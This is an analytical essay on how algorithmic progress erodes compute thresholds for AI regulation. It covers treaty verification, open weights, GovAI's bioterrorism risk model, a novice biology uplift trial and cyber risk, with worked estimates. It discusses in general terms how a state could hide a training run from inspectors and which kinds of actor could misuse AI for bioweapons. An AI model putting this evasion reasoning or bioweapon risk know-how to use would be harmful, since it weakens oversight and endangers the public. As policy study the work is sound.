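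Chip supply would do little to limit these numbers. At the end of 2025, the chips outside the five largest owners could have carried out about 220 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Epoch AI reports that the world's compute capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the five largest owners kept the same share, the remaining chips could now carry out about 570 runs. Two years from now, if chip capacity grew 2.25-fold a year and each run needed a hundredth of the compute, they could carry out roughly 290,000.

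The table counts actors who could pay, most of whom never would. If a is 10 and h is 1.3, a 10^26 FLOP capability will cost as much in two years as 6 × 10^23 FLOP costs today. Perhaps 20 to 40 developers had already trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. So the count for the same capability, year and rate could be a few dozen or 85,000, depending on whether it includes only organisations that already train large models or everyone with enough money.

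### Where extrapolation breaks down

The formula will give an answer for any number of years, including answers that nobody should believe. At a rate of 60, three years of progress divides the compute needed by 216,000. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take

**10^26 / 60^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP**

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, struggled to stay on topic for a page and probably took between 1 and 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train. Someone with eight H100s would need about 40 hours and under $900 to train a model as good as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2026.

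Scher's data allow a rough test of how well each rate extrapolates. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, his fitted line implies that a similar score needed about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP by July 2025. The table shows what an analyst in 2023 would have predicted using each rate.

| Assumed rate | Predicted compute for July 2025 | Compared with 1.3 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 12 times too high |
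| 10 | 9.3 × 10^22 | 1.4 times too low |
| 16 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 4 times too low |
| 60 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 90 times too low |

This test is a bit biased against the high rates, because few developers were trying to match GPT-4 with as little compute as possible. Someone who tried might have done better than the line, though it's hard to believe they would have done 90 times better. The rates above 60 in Scher's data come from short series, and a one-off saving on an inefficient first model can't be repeated for the same capability.

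For longer forecasts, an analyst can cap the total gain. Epoch AI does this in the forecasting model that accompanies the Direct Approach, using the formula

**capped gain = L × (1 − e^(−v / L))**

where v is the gain without a limit and L is the largest gain possible. While v is much smaller than L, the formula gives almost exactly v. Once v is several times larger, it gives L. If L is 1,000, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today can never take less than 10^23, no matter how fast algorithms improve in the meantime.

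Nobody knows L. Epoch AI took its values from an internal poll. The median limit is a gain of about 160,000-fold over the algorithms of the early 2020s, and the parameters imply an 80% interval from about 180-fold to a trillion-fold. If the limit is near 180-fold, some recent estimates of progress imply that most of the possible gain has already been made, while a limit near a trillion-fold would have no effect for a decade or more.

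### Checking a published forecast

*How powerful AI gets cheap*, a 2025 essay by Choussat on the forum LessWrong, shows how much depends on these caps. Choussat estimates when small actors could train an AI with the scientific skill of a human expert, which could advise on building a biological weapon. He starts from the Direct Approach's upper bound of 10^35 FLOP. He assumes the effective compute a dollar buys triples every year until hardware has improved 250-fold and algorithms 10,000-fold.

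He concludes that a leading developer could pay for the run by the early 2030s. He also imagines a start-up in 2035 that raises $110 million to train such a model, and expects the cost to fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade.

The inputs don't produce these costs. Epoch AI's model, which Choussat's description follows closely, has a dollar buying 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023. The cost in that year is therefore

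**10^35 / (4 × 10^17) = $2.5 × 10^17**

and the two caps together allow it to fall by a factor of 250 × 10,000, or 2.5 million:

**$2.5 × 10^17 / 2,500,000 = $100 billion**

| Year | Cost from the stated inputs | Cost according to the essay |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | $13 trillion | Within a leading developer's budget |
| 2035 | $470 billion | $110 million |
| 2037 onwards | $100 billion | A few million dollars by about 2039 |

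Even if effective compute per dollar grew 13-fold a year, the cost would reach $100 billion by the end of 2028 and stay there. That is about two and a half times what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year, and only a handful of companies and states could afford it. Removing the caps but keeping threefold growth until 2039 would still leave a cost of nearly $6 billion. The essay's main worry, that weapons expertise will become cheap enough for almost anyone to train, doesn't follow from these numbers.

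Two features of Epoch AI's model may explain the discrepancy. The first is that it treats the Direct Approach's estimate as an upper bound and adjusts it down from 10^35 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^32. With that requirement, the final cost is about $140 million, close to what the imaginary start-up raises.

The second is that Epoch AI's 250-fold cap covers only the gains from specialising chips for AI, and ordinary chip improvements would add to these. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* projected that ordinary improvements would end between 2027 and 2035, at a peak of 10^14 to 10^15 single-precision operations a second. Assuming it lasts three years, the forecasting model's $5,000 chip performs about 2 × 10^13 operations a second in 2023, so another 5- to 50-fold improvement might be possible. Together with the lower requirement, that would reduce the cost to between $3 million and $28 million.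 The possible improvement is probably smaller, because the projected limit is a theoretical peak, while the 2023 figure is a speed that chips achieve in practice.

So the essay's costs are roughly what Epoch AI's full model could produce, but the inputs that the essay lists would give different costs. The model's equation for specialisation also appears to contain a misprint. It takes the larger of the projected gain and 250, but a cap would need the smaller. As written, the equation gives every chip the full 250-fold gain from the start.

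The essay's 10^35 FLOP is in one respect less absurd than it looks, because it refers to effective compute. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, concludes that runs beyond 10^35 physical FLOP would probably need radically different hardware. A 10,000-fold gain from algorithms would cut the physical run to 10^31 FLOP, which is within the range where Epoch AI expects delays within and between chips to stop training runs from growing.

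### What happens to a fixed legal threshold

A law that sets its threshold in FLOP is unaffected by chip prices, so h drops out of the formula. If the threshold is L FLOP, a capability that takes C0 today slips under it after

**t = log(C0 / L) / log(a)**

The table applies this calculation to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The third row uses the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. The last row assumes a gaming GPU runs at a quarter of an H100's speed.

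| Years until a 10^26 FLOP capability takes less than | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 16 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10^24 FLOP, the ban in the draft treaty | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a year on 16 H100s | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a year on one gaming GPU | 9.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

The entries at the bottom right are the least reliable because they extrapolate the fastest rates the furthest. Memory also limits a single gaming GPU, since 32 GB is only enough to train a model of about 2 billion parameters with the usual methods. A capability that needs a larger model would stay out of reach of that GPU even if training required few enough calculations.

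A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because developers keep making larger training runs. This creates more paperwork, yet the threshold still misses models that would have worried the people who set it. A regulator who judges the threshold by how many models it covers could easily conclude that it is becoming more effective.

A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up. If a is 10, a threshold that tracks a capability initially requiring 10^26 FLOP would fall to 10^23 after three years. Hundreds of existing models exceed that level, and the great majority are presumably harmless. A limit this low would interfere with a lot of ordinary work, as would one low enough to cover the small attacks that Puri simulated.

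Enforcement has to cover smaller computing clusters as algorithms become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could check that other countries were not carrying out large training runs. In its example, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 by 2024 if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, and 100 if it improved tenfold a year. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor many more sites over time, or monitor far more than necessary from the start.

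They also consider a state that hides its run by spreading it over 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and suppose that this makes the run 30% more expensive. They think a state determined to break the agreement could easily afford that. According to the formula, the state could also offset the extra 30% by waiting for algorithmic progress, which would take about six weeks if a is 10, or twelve weeks if a is 3.

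### Whether the erosion can be reversed

Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that would leave governments unable to restrain AI later, even if they all agreed that they should, and classifies each by how hard it would be to undo. He rates five as "almost impossible" to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress. He rates the spread of chips to places that governments can't track as difficult to reverse, and the defeat of monitoring equipment as reversible.

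The ranking makes sense because inspectors can confiscate any undeclared chips they find and engineers can repair a monitoring device, but no government can make thousands of people forget a better way to train a model. The compute needed therefore falls permanently, and later discoveries can only lower it further.

Governments could still try to slow the discoveries. Barnett thinks they would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold development back for more than a few months. The formula roughly supports this. If a dangerous capability takes ten times as much compute as the law allows, that margin lasts only about two years when a is 3, one year when a is 10, and less than seven months when a is 60.

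One method he suggests is to keep track of the researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a secret government programme that recruited many of them might attract attention. The method would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, and it would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

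Barnett also argues that there will be no clear warning. Nobody knows how much untracked hardware is too much, or can be sure what a model will be able to do until it is trained, so governments might learn only afterwards that they had passed the point of no return. He therefore wants them to start now with measures that cost little, such as tracking chips and encouraging small users to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying them. These measures would preserve the option of stopping AI development later without stopping it now.

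Pilz and colleagues offer the best reply. They expect the largest developers to reach each dangerous capability first. If the most capable models pose the worst risks, governments can deal with those risks by watching a few very large users of compute, "at least for a time". A fixed threshold would still be useful for this because it would continue to cover the largest developers. Even Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring the largest users may be enough if the concern is the highest capability at any given time.

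This reply depends on how much time the leaders' head start gives everyone else to prepare. Suppose a leader reaches a dangerous capability with a run of 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long it would take before others could reach the same capability if h is 1.3.

| Follower's budget | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19 million (10^25 FLOP today) | 3.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
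| $190,000 (10^23 FLOP today) | 6.8 years | 3.6 years | 2.1 years |

For later capabilities, the leaders' head start gets longer if their budgets grow faster than everyone else's. When a is 10, the head start grows by about five months for each year that a leader triples its spending while a follower's budget stays the same.

In an essay from early 2025, Epoch AI argued that better algorithms encourage this growth because they make large training runs more rewarding. Spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Epoch wrote that DeepSeek's new designs for V3 should improve the largest models too, whereas distillation mostly helps followers. But it warned that spending might level off. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then fell as a share of GDP, even though computers kept getting cheaper. If AI followed the same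 pattern, the head start would stop growing.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their argument, which is that attackers in some fields, perhaps including biotechnology, may have such an advantage that even a much better model can't provide a defence. In those fields a head start only delays the harm, and they recommend that governments act early to restrict the spread of the capability. Barnett's concern about erosion applies fully to such capabilities. If defenders can counter a capability within a year or two, a threshold that gives early warning may be enough, even if it doesn't stop the capability from spreading.

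Both arguments weaken if someone releases the model's weights. Recent open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months on hacking tests, which is shorter than any wait in the last table. The head start that Pilz and colleagues rely on would last for years only if every developer able to train such a model kept the weights private and protected them from theft.

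## Adjusting the count for skill, materials, intent and defence

If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, about 85,000 actors could afford to reproduce today's 10^26 FLOP capabilities in two years. Almost none of them would cause a catastrophe, because they lack a team that can train such a model, the means to carry out an attack with its help, or the wish to do so. The 85,000 is therefore an upper bound on the number of dangerous actors who train their own model. The upper bound for people who download or steal one is much higher.

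An analyst can narrow either count by multiplying it by the share of actors who meet each further condition:

**expected catastrophes per year = actors with compute × share with the skill × share who can get the materials × share who try that year × share that defences fail to stop**

Each share has to describe the actors who have met the earlier conditions, not the whole population. Someone who can carry out difficult laboratory work is probably better than average at avoiding the police, so multiplying population averages would understate the risk.

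### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes this kind of estimate for one narrow threat. He works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. His model covers individuals and groups of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It multiplies six numbers:

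**expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic**

"People" means those who could pay for the equipment, divided into three groups by level of education. Laboratory success is the chance of making a known virus in a working laboratory. Operational success covers what a laboratory experiment leaves out, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection.

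The evidence for these numbers is uneven. American statistics on degrees and household wealth give a fairly good estimate of the number of people, which Righetti scales up to the world, and natural pandemics indicate how many might die. He estimates the chance of laboratory success from interviews, error rates in other technical work, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed.

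The attempt rate is even harder to estimate. Past plots with chemical, biological and similar weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, while plots against American presidents suggest 0.1 per million people. Survey answers for science graduates range from 0.01 to 100, and he settles on 0.03.

He then imagines an AI system that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus within three months and also helps them plan an attack. The table shows his central values before and after.

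| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 570,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
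| Share of the total risk | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

The rows for capable people and share of the risk come from multiplying the other values. Righetti labels operational success in his tables as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but he uses it as a success rate in his calculations.

In his estimate, AI directly changes laboratory success. He also doubles the attempt rate for the two less expert groups, because people may be more willing to try something that is likely to work. He leaves operational success unchanged, although the imagined system helps with planning. He reasons that the original figure already assumed unusually able people, and that AI's help roughly makes up for the newcomers' lower average ability.

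His simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every value, give 89,000 capable people today and 981,000 with the AI system. Assuming a 20% chance that an attack turns into an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). With an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, he estimates that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

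These death figures appear to be medians of the simulations. The mean, which "expected deaths" normally refers to, would be higher because a few simulated outcomes are far worse than the rest. Multiplying the central values gives about 4,000 deaths a year today and 28,000 with the AI system.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed an earlier draft and gave their own numbers. The median expert thought the AI system would raise the yearly chance from 0.2% to 0.6%, a smaller increase than Righetti estimated. Some reviewers' ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. The reviewers had seen his estimates before giving their own, which probably pulled theirs closer to his.

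This model does not include compute, but compute affects when people can use such a system without working safeguards. While only well-protected closed models have the capability, few people get the higher success rates. Once someone releases the weights of an equally capable model, nearly everyone in the table could afford to use it. For this kind of attack, the training threshold mainly helps estimate when to switch from the first set of values to the second.

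### Which kinds of actor to fear most

Righetti builds partly on Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 risk-chain model, which compares different kinds of actor. In a risk chain, an attacker has to complete every step to succeed, so small differences in ability multiply.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors, who complete each step half the time, and 10 strong ones, who complete each step 95% of the time. If an attack takes 12 steps, the expected number who could succeed is

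**weak: 10,000 × 0.5^12 ≈ 2.4**

**strong: 10 × 0.95^12 ≈ 5.4**

If the attack takes 12 steps, the strong actors are the greater danger, even though the weak ones outnumber them a thousand to one. But if it takes only four, 625 weak actors and 8 strong ones could succeed. AI can similarly increase the danger from weak actors without removing any steps. Raising their chance of completing each step from 50% to 70% would increase the number who could complete all 12 from about 2 to 138.

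The same shift happens in the GovAI model. People with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk today, although they make up only a sixth of those capable. With the imagined AI system, science graduates account for most of the risk. A government that watches a small number of specialists could therefore be watching the wrong people in a few years.

The shift depends on helping people who would otherwise give up early. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. In the survey responses he used, 63% of the successes among science graduates came from people who worked for at least a year. An AI system that helped only this persistent minority would add few capable people, so a large increase would require it to help novices succeed within three to six months.

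### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on laboratory success comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). Righetti is one of its two senior authors. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. Participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

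Participants were randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group could use the internet, with language models blocked. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

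The AI group did better on parts of the work. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they planned only after seeing the data, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes the possibility that AI has no effect.

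The models struggled most with the task that required working out specific materials, and often gave wrong answers. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

On the central estimate, these models helped much less than the system in Righetti's scenario. A 1.4-fold improvement would raise the success rate of science graduates from 1% to 1.4%, whereas his scenario raises it to 11%. But the trial doesn't quite rule out a gain of 10 percentage points, as in his scenario, because a 2.6-fold increase on the internet group's 6.6% would add slightly more than that.

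The internet group's result is also some reason to doubt his starting value of 1%, because more than 6% of these novices finished even though they had only 156 hours. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and no need for secrecy, and 84% attended at least 35 sessions, which is far more persistence than he expects from real attackers. They also made a different virus from the one he used as a benchmark.

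There appears to be no comparable trial of 2026 models. The companies' own tests suggest that newer models are more capable, but the earlier trial is a good reason not to treat those test scores as a direct measure of laboratory success. The AI models in that trial already did better than experts on some written biology tests in 2025, yet most of the people using them still failed.

### Cyber attacks have fewer physical steps

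An attacker who wants to damage computer systems doesn't need a laboratory or controlled materials, and the model can do much of the work instead of just advising a person. So in the formula above, the share of actors who can get the materials is close to 1, and the share with the skill depends mostly on the model. In the British and American tests, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts without a human hacker guiding each step.

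The share of people who try is also likely to be much higher for hacking than for bioterrorism. Few people gain anything from starting an epidemic, but crime against companies can pay very well, as it did in the email fraud that Puri studied. Applying the bioterrorism attempt rate to hacking would therefore greatly undercount attackers.

Compute is a better measure of danger for cyber attacks than for biological attacks, because a hacker with ten times as many chips can attack roughly ten times as many networks, so counting all actors equally is misleading. One actor with thousands of chips could do more damage than hundreds of actors with a single server each.

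Most cyber attacks are not catastrophes, so the formula needs another factor for the chance that a successful attack kills many people, perhaps by disabling hospitals or power supplies. There is little evidence for estimating that chance. Many capable hackers may cause frequent financial losses without creating a high risk of mass death.

### Using the leaders' head start for defence

The share of attacks that defences fail to stop may depend on how long governments and companies have to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use the time before others catch up to warn governments and build defences with their stronger models. For instance, a leading model could find weaknesses in software so that the software's owners can repair them before weaker models find them.

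The leaders might keep an advantage even if their models stopped improving, because they could still run many more copies. Governments could also use the interval to control laboratory equipment and require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Heim and Pilz add that it may sometimes make sense to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

All of this depends on people acting during the interval. A developer may not notice a dangerous capability until its model is widely used. Companies may have no commercial reason to build defences, so governments might have to pay for them. Some defences also need legal permission or intrude on privacy. A system that protects people from AI-written manipulation, for example, might have to read their private messages.

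Even a well-used head start might not be enough if attacking is much easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a very good model for predicting protein structures might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before millions of people can get it.

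The defender's model also needs to be clearly better than the attacker's. That is likely when the attacker is an individual, but an authoritarian state could train a model close to the frontier. If the leading models were hard to control, using them for defence would add a danger of its own.

The cost formula shows roughly how quickly defences would have to improve. With the budget distribution used earlier, the number of actors who can afford a capability grows 13-fold a year if a is 10 and h is 1.3. A new defence that stopped nine attacks in ten would offset 11 months of that growth, or 20 months of the slower growth if a were 3. The growth would end once everyone with the skill and materials could afford the compute. Any defence added after that would lower the risk for longer.

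Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tests, so publishing weights can shorten the interval to about that long. That is enough time to repair some software but probably too little to prepare for a new disease. If a capable model's weights are already public when someone discovers the danger, defenders have no lead time.

### A worked calculation

The following example starts from the 85,000 actors who could pay for the training run in two years. The other values are hypothetical. The last column shows how the yearly risk changes when one value moves across its range and the others stay at their central values.

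| Condition | Central value | Range | Yearly risk across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay for the training run | 85,000 actors | 6,500 to 220,000 | 0.007% to 0.2% |
| Has the skill to train the model | 5% | 1% to 20% | 0.02% to 0.3% |
| Can turn its help into a working attack | 10% | 3% to 30% | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| Tries in a given year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009% to 8% |
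| Defences fail to stop the attack | 20% | 10% to 50% | 0.04% to 0.2% |

The central values give

**85,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.00001 × 0.2 = 0.00085**

or about one catastrophe in 1,200 years. Skill and materials reduce the 85,000 actors to 425, and the attempt rate then removes nearly all of those.

Most of the uncertainty comes from intent. Its range is as wide as the range of survey answers about science graduates in Righetti's study, and can change the result 10,000-fold. The range for the number of actors can change the result only 34-fold, so better estimates of compute would do little to settle how high the risk is.

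The number of actors matters more for how the risk changes over time. If that number kept growing 13-fold a year and the other values stayed the same, the risk would pass 1% within about a year. Nobody has a similar reason to expect intent to grow that fast.

A more capable AI model could raise several of these values together. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

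Releasing the weights would change the example in a similar way. Attackers would no longer need the skill to train a model, so the 5% in the second row would rise to nearly 100% and the yearly risk from 0.085% to about 1.7%. This estimate doesn't include the additional actors who could afford to run the model but not to train it.
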